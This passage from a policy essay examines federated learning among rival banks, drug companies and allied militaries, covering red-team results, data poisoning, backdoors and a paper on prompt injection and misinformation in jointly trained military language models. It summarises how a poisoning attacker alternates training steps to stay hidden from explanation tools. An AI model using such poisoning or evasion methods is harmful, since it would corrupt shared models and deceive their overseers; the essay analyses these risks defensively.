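Independent "red teams" then attacked the best entries. They could read the competitors' technical papers before the attack period. DrivenData's *Problem Description*, written for the British red teams, says they would then receive the source code, the trained models, the test data and every message between the participants and the coordinator. Few real attackers would have all of that. But the American teams had only two and a half weeks, while an intelligence service could take years.

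The red team that won the American contest, from ETH Zurich, concentrated on the banks' flags. NIST reports that the team's attacks exposed these flags with near-perfect accuracy and worked against different designs. Two of its members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), say in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that the team "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated", but a non-disclosure agreement kept them from giving details.

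The team probably didn't extract private data in every "compromise". Dekoninck and Dimitrov also describe systems that were fairly secure but gave answers close to random. In the pandemic track, the team showed that the entries did no better than models each site could have trained alone with more privacy.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov were surprised by how many systems were flawed, even before anyone attacked the cryptography, because their designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact. In *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), an article by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (formerly CDEI) and NIST, Michael Fenton of the British red-team winner Trūata said that small flaws in the overall design can cause privacy breaches. He said these flaws typically appear when designers try to save time and money by adding privacy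 features to an existing system.

Mat Weldon, of Britain's Office for National Statistics, told the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit that red-teaming a federated system is harder than designing a new one, because each system is different and every part needs its own tests. This would be especially hard for a classified project, because the partners would need skilled attackers with the right clearances, both at the start and after every major redesign.

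### Poisoned data were outside the contest

The official brief's section on privacy threats told competitors to consider malicious participants and coordinators, but there a malicious bank meant one that tries to learn other people's secrets. The brief also said the participating organisations could be trusted, and that the danger came from outsourced computing or from intruders in a bank's systems. NIST's *Competition Rules* (2022) likewise asked the red teams to test how well the entries protected privacy.

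The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), another joint article with NIST, confirms that the contest data included nothing invalid or poisoned. Entries did not have to withstand Byzantine participants, though some could resist certain kinds of dishonesty. Winning a prize is therefore little evidence that a system would still work if a participating bank were dishonest.

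Only one of NIST's summaries of the American winners' designs mentions poisoning. That summary, from the pandemic track, presents encrypted updates as a defence, but encryption also hides poisoned updates.

In Visa's design, a bank that follows the protocol can only choose between two changes that the network has calculated, so it can't send a hugely multiplied update, but it can still lie about the flag. If a money launderer bribes an employee to mark 50 suspicious accounts as normal, the training data will contain anomalous payments into apparently normal accounts, and the model will learn to rely less on the flag. Payments into those 50 accounts will then score 0.2 instead of 0.9. The protocol hides the flags from Swift and the other banks, which are the most likely to question them.

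### Checking data that nobody may inspect

Honest banks can also cause problems. Innovate UK Business Connect warned that real banks may use different flags or interpret them differently. One bank might put an account "under monitoring" after a single complaint, while another might do so only after a police request. The contest avoided this by giving all the banks the same codes and clean, consistent data.

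Sikha Pentyala, whose team came second in the American financial crime track, told the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit that data scientists spend much of their time cleaning and preparing data. There is very little research on how to do this when they cannot see another site's records. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, whose University of Liverpool team won a prize in the British contest, added that the coordinator has no benchmark for judging participants and struggles to tell an attack from a merely poor update.

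The unit expected automatic checks such as those in FLTrust and EIFFeL to reach practical use within a few years. In November 2024, most of this research was not yet available in the software developers would use.

A simpler method is already available to banks. Each could run the same checking program on its own records and report only totals, such as the share of accounts with each flag. If most banks had 1% of accounts under monitoring and one had 30%, they would probably find that it used that flag differently. The totals would not expose the bribed employee, because 50 accounts in a million change the share by only 0.005 percentage points. Somebody would have to compare individual flags with the bank's case files, and the banks would have to agree in advance who could do that.

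### Threat models, costs and immature software

Partners must also decide which attackers their system should resist, which security engineers call choosing a threat model. A system designed for participants who are curious but follow the rules is cheaper to build than one designed for participants who lie. But the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit says it is often hard to know which assumption is realistic, and Huang and Dong say there is no formal way to compare threat models. The competition brief shows that two banks could both ask for protection against "malicious participants" and mean different things.

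*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), an earlier article by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, compares the costs of federated learning with those of pooling the data. Federated learning saves the cost of copying everything to a central database and protecting it there, and new records don't have to move before the next round of training. But the partners may need secure hardware or slow calculations on encrypted data. They also have to find scarce specialists and use less mature software than ordinary machine-learning developers do. The unit gave no figures because the balance depends so much on the project.

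Where the law forbids pooling data, it is more useful to compare the federated model with the best model that one bank or agency could build by itself than with a model trained on pooled data.

### Swift's trials with 13 banks

Swift made that comparison two years after the contest. In December 2024, Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) announced on Google Cloud's website that Swift was working with Google Cloud on federated fraud detection and planned a test system with synthetic data. Swift (2025) reported the results the following September. Thirteen financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, took part in the trials, which used ten million artificial transactions.

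In one trial, the institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the other, they trained a shared model to find anomalous payments. Swift says this model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

This is encouraging, but the announcement leaves out much of what a bank would need to know. Swift doesn't give the detection rates, which could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. It also doesn't give the rate of false alarms. A bank might prefer the old model to one that catches 40 frauds instead of 20 but wrongly stops 1,000 payments instead of 100. Because the transactions were artificial, whether the result holds for real payments depends on how closely the invented frauds resemble real ones.

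Swift says that privacy-enhancing technologies protected the data throughout. It does not say who ran the coordinator, which attackers the designers had in mind, or whether anyone checked the institutions' updates for poisoning.

Neither the prize challenges nor these trials produced a national system running on live payments. The competition's organisers chose synthetic data to reduce the security burden on competitors. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions but wanted more institutions to join first, and gave no date. Neither the organisers nor Swift cited mistrust between banks as a reason for not using real transactions.

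Real data would also raise questions that did not arise in the contest. The last article in the government series, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), acknowledges that neither the challenges nor the articles dealt with real data held in several jurisdictions. It also announces that British and American disease registries would explore joint analysis of rare childhood cancers, because no single country has enough cases. In 2025, NIST ran another exercise, in which teams attacked federated models trained on soybean and cancer data at different levels of privacy.

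## Rival drug companies train a shared model

Ten rival drug companies went further than the banks by training a shared model on real trade secrets. Their project, MELLODDY, ran from 2019 to 2022 with money from the European Union and the drug industry. The companies, which included AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, wanted to predict from a compound's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, so that chemists could make fewer compounds that fail.

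Patents do not yet cover most of these data (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, 2022). A rival that learned of a single compound might guess a company's plans. The companies could not even compare their collections, because similarities between two firms' compounds are also sensitive (*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*). Hugo Ceulemans of Janssen said the companies were eager to join once they learned they could do so without endangering their databases (Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development*, 2019).

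### What the companies shared and what they kept

The model had a shared "trunk", which turned each compound into a list of numbers. Each company had a private "head", which used those numbers to predict the results of its own tests.

Suppose the trunk turns a compound into two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1. Company A's head multiplies these by 1 and 2 and adds the results to predict a toxicity of 1.0. Company B's head multiplies them by 3 and −1 and adds the results, which gives 2.3 as its prediction of how strongly the compound blocks an enzyme. Both companies help to train the trunk, but neither sees the other's head. Two intelligence agencies could similarly train a trunk on satellite images without telling each other which objects their heads look for, though the trunk might still leak some information.

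Each company prepared its own data using a shared manual and a shared program that checked whether the values were plausible. The companies then removed the original chemical structures and the names of the tests, so the platform held only a coded description of each compound and numbered columns of results. The codes were still sensitive, and the project's risk analysis listed them as a possible target for attackers.

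### Who ran the platform

Two technology companies ran the central accounts on Amazon's cloud. Owkin, from Paris, managed the coordinator, and Kubermatic, from Hamburg, managed the shared code and the system for issuing digital keys. Each drug company kept its data in its own account and removed the account's internet access before uploading anything. Only the company's staff could enter it, so outside engineers had to help fix faults without seeing the system.

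The companies used secure aggregation to hide their separate updates to the trunk, and added a second mask that all ten knew but Owkin did not. In the earlier example, A, B and C sent 29, −2 and −6, and the coordinator got a total of 21. If each also adds a shared secret of 50, the coordinator gets 171, and only the participants know to subtract 150. Owkin could therefore combine the updates without learning either the separate updates or the true total. Sandia, by contrast, receives the other weapons laboratories' weights separately.

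A coordinator that can't read the companies' updates can't filter out bad ones. It also can't measure each company's contribution, which Oldenhof and colleagues say is often critical if partners want to sell a model and divide the money. Companies with more data had more influence on the shared trunk. The team tried giving the companies more equal influence, but the original weighting worked better.

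### What the auditors checked

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Experts from each drug company then reviewed the code and the audit findings, and all ten companies approved the result. At least three companies then had to review every change to the code before it went live. These checks meant that no company had to rely on Owkin's account, or a single competitor's, of what the software did.

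Oldenhof and colleagues do not list what Cirosec found. They also do not say when the audit took place, so it is unclear whether the first of the project's three yearly training runs had to wait for it.

The platform recorded every training task, including its code, its data and the earlier tasks it depended on. This record resembles the chain of reports in ExclaveFL, but lacks signed evidence from the hardware. A company could trace how the trunk was trained, but would have to trust that the other companies' machines had run the tasks as recorded.

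The team also considered how much an update would reveal. Membership inference on one company's update was right more than 90% of the time, so a rival could use it to learn which compounds the company had studied. Differential privacy would have reduced accuracy too much. With secure aggregation, an attacker could still learn that somebody had used a compound, but not who.

That protection works only if the same companies take part in every round. If signs of a compound disappear from the combined update when company J leaves, J probably had the compound. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. A state that wants to leave a joint project after a political dispute may be unwilling to wait for two others to leave with it.

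### No defence against sabotage

The risk analysis assumed that every company would follow the rules, even if it tried to learn the others' secrets. The team argued that a company that corrupted its training data would hurt its own model most, so it had no real incentive to do this while it needed a good model.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur could train a second model on its own data and use that one, losing only the benefit of taking part. It could also plant a backdoor without reducing anyone's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The private heads probably make a precise backdoor harder, because the attacker cannot see how another company's head uses the trunk. Auditing the code would not expose false data.

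The assumption may still have been reasonable for ten companies that wanted a better model and had reputations to protect. It would not hold for a foreign intelligence service that had broken into one of them, or a government that joined a project mainly to damage it.

### A small gain for every company

Heyndrickx and colleagues (2022), in *MELLODDY*, report that the data contained more than 2.6 billion results, covering over 21 million compounds and 40,000 tests. The *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling* published the peer-reviewed version in 2023. Most of the results came from cruder screening tests used only to help train the model. Oldenhof and colleagues count about 100 million results from the tests that the companies mainly wanted to predict.

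All ten companies gained from the shared model. It typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% of the gap at estimating how active they were.

The score for sorting compounds was the area under the precision–recall curve, as in the bank contest. Companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, according to a later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A company that started at 0.7 was 0.3 short of a perfect score, and closing 4% of that gap would raise its score by 0.012, to 0.712. The shared model could also make confident predictions for a wider range of new compounds. Oldenhof and colleagues put that increase at 10%, and the review put it at 12%.

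The gains were much larger for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and processes a drug, probably because different companies measure similar things there. Companies could also choose the better of the shared model and their own for each test, which suggests that the shared model was not always better. More data kept improving the results, but by less and less. An extra partner may therefore add little to the model while still adding another party that the others have to trust.

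Computing for the final year cost $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company if split equally. This excludes staff time and the audit. Most companies would have worried more about a leak than about the cost.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the gain matters. If taking part is worth G to a company and costs C, and a leak would cost L, the company should join only if the probability of a leak is below

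(G − C) / L

Suppose the better model is worth $5 million to a company, taking part costs $1 million and a leak would cost $400 million. The company can accept up to a 1% chance of a leak. If the better model is worth only $2.5 million, the limit falls to under 0.4%, so joining for a small gain is worthwhile only if the protection is very good.

### Protein models in 2025 and 2026

Drug companies have since used federated learning to predict how a protein and a potential drug fit together. AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3, its open-source equivalent, learned from public protein structures. Only about 2% of these include a drug-like molecule, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, and drug companies hold thousands more that do. In October 2025, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in a project to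 train OpenFold3 on their private structures (Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). Apheris, a Berlin company, supplies the platform and combines the companies' model updates.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the controls. Each company's security staff vetted the software before running it inside the company's own systems, which allowed only outgoing connections. The companies agreed on data formats and quality standards, then each checked its own structures, because no one could inspect them centrally. Every company had to finish a round before the next round could begin, and a company that was not ready had to wait for a later training cycle. During testing, Apheris found and fixed a memory leak in a component of NVFlare, which the weapons laboratories also use.

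The companies trained the model on 20,167 structures and tested it on another 1,056. The share of high-quality predictions of how the two molecules meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share that placed the drug correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% (Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*). On MELLODDY's measure, each increase closed about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

However, these figures measure improvement over the public OpenFold3, while MELLODDY compared the shared model with each company's own. Apheris says the new model also beat every version trained on a single company's structures, but its summary does not give the margin, which is what a company gains by joining. Inc. Russia adds that the work has not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers cannot freely test the model.

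There is also less public evidence about security than there was for MELLODDY. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* says that tests with simulated attacks confirm that the models do not leak sensitive information, but it gives no results. It calls the updates "privacy-preserving" without naming the method, so it is unclear whether Apheris can read them separately. It mentions no defence against poisoning.

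The companies seem satisfied enough to continue. In September 2026, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson joined AstraZeneca in a second project, on how tightly molecules bind to proteins, and they expect the final models in early 2027 (Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*).

Another group has found a way to check some of its data. Tech.eu's *Berlin's Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026) reports that AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck and Takeda will contribute antibody sequences, and that an outside company, Ginkgo Datapoints, will oversee production of the antibodies and test them all. Members can't falsify the test results because they don't run the tests. They have to trust Ginkgo instead, and two university scientists will oversee its scientific work. Allies could ask one laboratory to label all their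 images in the same way, but that laboratory would have to see the images.

### What the contracts cover

The weapons laboratories could rely on a memorandum because one agency oversaw them all. Rival companies need a contract that works without such an agency. The public accounts of MELLODDY and the protein-structure network give only some of the terms:

| Question | MELLODDY | Protein-structure network |
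|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Ten companies; the platform's designers suggest joining or leaving only in groups | Members choose their projects and must complete security approval first |
| Who controls the original data? | Each company | Each company |
| How may members use the model? | They planned to use it internally | They may run it and adapt it in their own systems |
| Who owns the shared model? | Not reported | The members that took part |
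| May members inspect each other's data? | No | No |
| What is the penalty for a breach? | Not reported | Not reported |
| What happens to the model if a member leaves? | Not reported | Not reported |

The contracts may well settle the unreported points in private. Withdrawal is particularly awkward because the shared model has already learned from the departing member's data, and that member may hold a copy trained on everyone else's. A contract can require the member to delete its copy, but the others would find it hard to confirm that none remained. Outsiders are easier to exclude than former members. When *Nature* reported on the protein-structure network, the network had no plans to release its model beyond its members (Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*).

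Companies of unequal strength sometimes make a different bargain. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes how Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and trains those models on their data in return. A large state could offer its smaller allies something similar, but they would then depend on it for access to the model.

### Which conditions hold between states

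The ten companies in MELLODDY were roughly comparable. Each had built up its own collection of data over many years, so each could contribute something but also had something to lose. A few allied countries of similar size might be in the same position, but many alliances are less equal.

Companies can also sue each other, which intelligence services are unlikely to do. Even when companies are based in different countries, their contract can name a court to hear disputes and award damages. An ally that broke the rules might instead lose access to future models, which would deter it only if it valued those models.

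Finally, a company can estimate what a leak would cost. If a rival learns of a promising compound, the company may lose a patent and the sales it would have brought, and money can make up for much of that. A government would find it much harder to estimate the harm from an informant being exposed or an adversary learning what its satellites can see. Without an estimate of L, it cannot work out how much risk to accept for a better model.

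States may have more to gain than drug companies, though. MELLODDY's companies already had usable models, so sharing could add only a little. An agency with almost no examples of a new weapon might gain far more from an ally that has many, and could reasonably accept more risk in return. The ally would gain much less, and its data would be the most exposed.

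## Training models across allied armed forces

Allied armed forces see different terrain, equipment and tactics, so each could contribute something to a shared model. In DAIS ITA, a research alliance that ran from 2016 to 2021, American and British researchers studied how to train such a model. The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked with an IBM-led group of universities and companies. DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) describes the work as basic research. The alliance produced publications, software, early demonstrators and trained researchers, and left the development of any system for troops to later programmes.

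### Partners who choose what to accept

In federated averaging, every partner gets the same model, including whatever the others put into it. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes designs that let each partner choose what to accept. In the simplest, partners offer each other training data, and each takes the parts that look sound and useful. Most researchers would not call this federated learning, because the raw data move. In a more advanced design, partners exchange models they have trained locally. Each partner converts the models it receives into a compatible form, accepts all or part of them, and merges what it accepts.

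A partner can then refuse one ally's contribution without leaving the project, but it needs a way to judge what the contribution is worth. If Britain tests an American model on British images and finds that it adds nothing, the model may be poor, or it may recognise equipment that Britain has never photographed. Verma and colleagues list this problem among the challenges they worked on, along with partners who label their data differently, use different types of model and trust each other to different degrees.

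DAIS ITA also developed "one-shot federation" for partners with poor connections. Each partner sends a description of how its data are distributed, and a server generates artificial examples from the descriptions and trains a model on them. Partners don't have to stay synchronised over many rounds, and DAIS ITA says this model performs as well as one trained on the pooled data. Partners could also inspect the artificial examples, which are easier to interpret than a model update. But the description may be sensitive, because if most of the images generated from a navy's description show one foreign port, its partners learn which port it watches.

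### What a hostile partner could do

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied one malicious participant acting alone. The attacker wanted the shared model to misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence. To stay hidden, the attacker alternated between training steps that reduced the model's error on ordinary examples and steps that pushed it towards the wrong answers on the chosen inputs.

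The attack worked even when the researchers tightly restricted what the attacker could do. They also used tools that show which parts of an input most influenced a decision. These tools produced nearly the same pictures for the poisoned model as for a clean one, so an officer who used them to check the model would probably notice nothing wrong.

DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* reports that researchers later tested the attack in a peer-to-peer network, and tested a defence against attackers who worked together. The defence keeps only the k largest entries of each update and then caps the update's length. For example, if k is 2 and the cap is 0.5, the update (0.8, 0.1, −0.05, 0.6) is first reduced to (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). This has a length of 1, so the cap halves it to (0.4, 0, 0, 0.3). An attacker can therefore change only a few weights in each round, and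 only by a limited amount.

DAIS ITA says it can prove a limit on the attacker's influence, but its summary gives no success rates for the attack or the defence. DAIS ITA puts the work at readiness level 3, which means an experimental proof of concept on the usual nine-point scale. It also suggests combining the defence with secure aggregation, which would require each partner to prove that it had trimmed and capped its own update.

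### Devices that lose contact

A US Office of Naval Research project at Virginia Tech covers military devices with little computing power that often lose their connection to the coordinator. An enemy who captures or hacks one of these devices could make it send different information to different neighbours. Allies who trained without a coordinator would be open to the same attack, but they could detect it by comparing hashes of the updates they had each received.

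The project has four parts. The first is to develop attestation for the data and the training program, including for devices that can report only occasionally. Sentinel, the recorder that checks how a drone trained, is this kind of tool, although it covers the program much better than the data. The second is to design robust aggregation that can give more weight to devices with good attestation results. The third is to let devices reach decisions together while they are cut off, and the fourth is to make all this work with limited computing power and bandwidth.

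Virginia Tech's plan for cut-off devices assumes that those close together on a battlefield observe much the same things, so a device that disagrees with its neighbours is suspect. That seems reasonable for a dozen drones above one valley, but it would work badly for five countries watching different borders, where a partner's disagreement may be its most useful contribution.

### Four dangers for military language models

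Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, consider allies who train a language model together. They name four vulnerabilities:

- Secret data leakage, in which someone questions the shared model repeatedly until it reveals, say, the location of a missile.
- Free-riding, in which a member withholds its own intelligence.
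- System disruption, in which an attacker inserts prompts that cause subtle errors about missions or equipment.
- Misinformation, in which a member puts false claims into its training data or weights and the updates spread them.

They treat all four as forms of prompt injection, which normally means hiding instructions in text that a trained model reads. Free-riding and misinformation happen mostly during training, so a defence that inspects only prompts would miss them.

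Lee and colleagues' main technical proposal is a war game between language models. "Red team" models attack the shared model, "blue team" models develop defences, and military experts review both. Once the defences are good enough, other models watch for unusual behaviour in use and refer serious problems to people. In a parallel process, language models draft security policies, experts revise them, and an oversight committee approves them. Their perspective paper reports no experiments.

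An alliance that red-teamed a jointly trained model for secrets would have to decide who runs the red team. If the team extracts a secret, its members learn it, and it may belong to another country. Each state could instead search the weights it has trained for its own secrets before sending those weights to anyone. Only that state knows what to look for, and a successful search would reveal nothing to anyone else. Its allies would have to trust that it had searched properly, but it would have a strong incentive to do so.

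### Does federation protect sovereignty and isolate attackers?

Some supporters think federated learning already solves much of this. In RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), the analyst Vanessa Geidel proposes that Australia and its neighbours train shared models on cyberattacks, disinformation and shipping. She argues they could do so "without compromising data sovereignty".

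Whether that is true depends on what sovereignty covers. If it means that records stay in the country and under its law, federated learning preserves it. If it also means deciding what other countries may learn from the records, the evidence is against her. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that one participant can recover sentences that the others trained on. Larger datasets leaked much less, but RAND still overstates the protection when it says that federated learning "anonymizes" data. Differential privacy could provide a formal guarantee, but it would reduce accuracy by an amount that small groups would struggle to accept. The commentary does not discuss leakage from updates, or poisoning.

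Geidel's case is strongest for the low-risk projects she suggests starting with. A model that spots fake news sites can leak a few examples without endangering anyone, but one trained on naval tracking data might reveal which ships a country follows. Her examples of success are also mostly domestic, such as a fraud detector that the Taiwanese company Fubon set up, so they are weak evidence for how well the method would work between partners under different governments.

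One compromised participant can poison federated training, and plain federated averaging contains no safeguard against this. The partners have to add caps, filters or attestation, each of which fails against some attacks. Filmore, who runs a consultancy that serves government clients, accepts the risk of poisoning in *Decentralized Defense*, an article for the American defence association AFCEA. The article nevertheless claims that federated learning brings safeguards that help to "detect and isolate" attacks.

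Her claim is partly true for theft, because an intruder who breaks into one agency cannot read the others' archives. But a single breach can expose every agency to sabotage, because an intruder who can alter one agency's updates can influence the model that all of them use. Filmore also says federated learning suits "zero trust", the security principle that no user or machine counts as safe by default. But that principle requires someone to check every contribution, which federated learning makes difficult.

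### What Britain and Ukraine agreed instead

In August 2026, Britain and Ukraine chose a simpler arrangement. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use Avengers AI Labs, a platform that Ukraine's defence ministry runs for training military models. The agreement also covers joint models and secure access to data and computing power, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine, UK team up to develop AI-powered military technology*.

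Ukraine's AI training platform, Avengers Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled images from the war, mostly from the country's battle-management system, DELTA. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its troops, and that British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset. According to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), the Ukrainian defence ministry's terms let the companies train and test models on the images but give them no direct access to the images themselves.

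Under these terms, British companies get supervised access to Ukraine's data. They bring their models to a platform that Ukraine controls, and Ukraine can watch what runs there and stop it. Unlike in federated learning, nobody combines updates from separate national archives, so a dishonest company could spoil only its own model.

Both sides still have to trust each other to some extent. The companies rely on labels they can't fully inspect and trust Ukraine not to copy their models. A trained model also has to leave the platform before a drone can use it, and it may contain some memorised data. Anonymising and delaying the data limit the harm if it leaks this way.

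The arrangement seems to appeal to other governments. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. By November, Denmark had joined Britain on the platform, and *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (LB.ua, 2026) says both countries train and test their own models there.

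Training in Ukraine suits these countries because the most valuable data are all there. If Britain wanted a model also trained on secret British images, a company could train it in Ukraine first and then continue in Britain. Britain would not have to show Ukraine its images, but Ukraine would not get the improved model unless Britain chose to share it. Federated learning becomes worth the trouble only when both countries have secret data and both want the resulting model.

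### Are weights trained on secrets themselves secret?

If weights count as classified, sending an update to an ally releases classified information to a foreign government. Federated learning would then let a state share updates instead of raw data, but the state would still have to decide whether to release them. The three American weapons laboratories needed a memorandum before they could exchange weights, even though one agency oversaw them all.

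Executive Order 13526, the 2009 American order on classified information, extends a document's classification to new material that restates its contents or puts them in a new form. The order does not mention model weights. An official could reasonably argue that weights trained on secret reports are the same information in a new form, particularly if someone can extract sentences from the reports. Another could argue that a model trained to recognise tanks restates its training images no more than an experienced analyst does. However, analysts who have seen secret images hold clearances and can be prosecuted for disclosing what they know, while anyone with a copy of the weights can query the model.

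The classification of a model's weights should depend on how much of the training data an outsider could extract from them, but Kotevska and colleagues concede that nobody has validated a way to measure this for systems as large as the weapons laboratories'. Until somebody does, the cautious course is to classify the weights at the same level as the most secret data used to train them, and to lower that level only after a review.

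If a model carries the same restrictions as its training data, allies may be unable to share a model they trained together. Suppose countries A to E train a model, but B's data may go only to A, C and D. A model that has learned from B's data can't go to E, although E helped to train it. The countries would have to settle this before the first round of training, because every round sends each of them a new model. Weights trained on classified data would also be classified, and an enemy could recover them from a drone it shot down. Before using the model at the front, the allies would have to protect the weights against capture or decide that losing them was acceptable.

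### Is mistrust what holds states back?

The argument that mistrust limits national use has five steps:

1. Allies gain most from a shared model when each has data the others lack.
2. The others cannot inspect those data, so they cannot tell whether a contribution is genuine.
3. A false contribution can do serious harm before anyone notices, and an honest one can leak secrets.
4. If that happens, no court or common authority can put it right.
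5. Governments will therefore keep their most sensitive data out of shared training.

The third step has the best evidence, though almost all of it comes from researchers attacking their own test systems. The first is plausible but has exceptions, since allies with similar data may still benefit from having more of it. The second is too strong, because a cleared inspector could examine some records on site and two allies sometimes photograph the same thing. The fourth is right about courts but leaves out that allies depend on each other for weapons, bases and intelligence. A government that sabotaged a shared model could lose that support as well as the model.

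The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, because it also requires the expected harm to exceed the expected benefit. Governments already act on allied intelligence reports that they cannot check. However, an analyst can see which country a report came from and discount it, while a model update is averaged with the others. Good records of each update would remove part of that difference. The argument is therefore strong against combining the most secret archives of states that have little leverage over each other, and much weaker against close allies training on less sensitive data.

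Slow progress could also have other causes. The most obvious is classification rules, which partly reflect mistrust but can outlast it, so two agencies that trust each other completely may still be unable to exchange weights. Networks and labels may be incompatible, although the weapons laboratories coped with different processors and DAIS ITA worked on the labelling problem. The price of computing is unlikely to be an obstacle, given how little the ten drug companies spent on it, but cleared engineers and secure computers are harder to obtain. The gain from joint training may also be too small, as it nearly was for some of those companies.

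Evidence from Britain suggests that armed forces face practical obstacles before they face problems of trust between allies. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. The interviewees described organisations that did not know what their peers in the same government were doing with AI. The defence ministry was also short of technical staff, secure computing and data infrastructure, and it would have all of these problems even if its allies were perfectly trustworthy.

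The weapons laboratories do not settle the question either, because their shared agency removed several of these obstacles at once. An unclassified shipping project like the one RAND proposes would be more informative, because secrecy rules would barely apply. If the partners still refused to combine updates, the likely reasons would be mistrust or too little to gain. Comparing the shared model with each country's own would help show which.

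### Rules an alliance would need

Allies that trained models together would have to set down in writing much of what a single authority can decide as it goes along. They would first need rules on who may join, for which Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform is a partial model. Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* reports that companies sign licences with the defence ministry, and that companies from partner countries must apply and pass a check. British companies must also clear Ukrainian export controls. An alliance would need to vet government networks instead of companies, and to check who else controls them, since one intruder could compromise two members that share a contractor.

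The members would then agree on a threat model detailed enough to settle later disputes. They should specify how many members may be compromised at once, whether a member government might itself be hostile, and whether anyone may see each member's individual updates. Five members who rely on a filter such as Krum should plan for at most one bad update, and even that assumes the other four updates are similar.

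To help show where its data came from, each member would publish a hash of its training data to the group before training starts. It would also keep a supporting record of which sensor took each image, when, and who labelled it. Members should also tell a cleared officer which outside suppliers they use. If three of five members buy from the same supplier, that supplier's mistakes could outweigh the contributions of the other two.

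Each member would test the model privately before using it. Keeping the test images secret prevents an attacker from training the model to pass the tests, and it protects whatever the images reveal. A member should be free to reject a version for its own forces, as the partners described by Verma and colleagues can. Explaining a rejection might give away a secret, so the agreement should not require an explanation. The other members would then have to decide how seriously to take the rejection.

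To trace faults, the group would need a log of every training round, with a copy of the shared model and each member's update. Storing the updates is a risk because attacks on them may improve. The group could encrypt them, require the agreement of four members to open them, and delete them on a fixed date. Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version from the log, works only if every aircraft, vehicle and office that uses the model can receive the replacement. A drone that is out of contact will go on using the bad version.

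Limits on use matter because passing a test for one task is little evidence that a model is fit for another. Missing one vehicle in ten might be acceptable for a model that sorts images for analysts, but not for one that picks targets. Uses also tend to expand. Three days after Britain signed its agreement with Ukraine, a defence source said the government was considering using the Avengers Labs data for target identification and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). An alliance could require new acceptance tests for each new use.

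The last rule would cover expulsion. As with the drug companies, nobody could confirm that an expelled member had deleted its copy of the model, so expulsion would protect only future versions.

### Who could do the checking

Existing bodies could do some of this work. Karner and colleagues found that British intelligence organisations test most of their AI themselves, because they started early and have the staff. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published a tool called Bailo that records each model and puts it through a technical review and a policy review. An alliance could use the same two reviews to approve each version of a shared model.

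Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how the defence ministry checks the safety, performance and legality of its technology in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". The ministry has a trials unit that tests systems in realistic conditions, which would suit acceptance tests on vehicles and camouflage. It also relies on contractors, and QinetiQ runs testing at 16 of its sites. One official hoped the government would set the standards, contractors would test against them, and the government would validate the results.

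That division of work could suit an alliance if its members don't all hire the same contractor. But Karner and colleagues say that classified data make it hard for organisations to tell outside testers what they need, let alone show them the data. The problem would be worse for smaller allies, because a country without its own testers would have to borrow an ally's and reveal its private acceptance test to them.

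### Five allies and one intruder

Suppose countries A to E follow these rules and train a model over 20 rounds to identify vehicles in drone images. Before round 12, a foreign intelligence service breaks into D's training computers. It wants the model to label a missile launcher with two white stripes as a civilian lorry.

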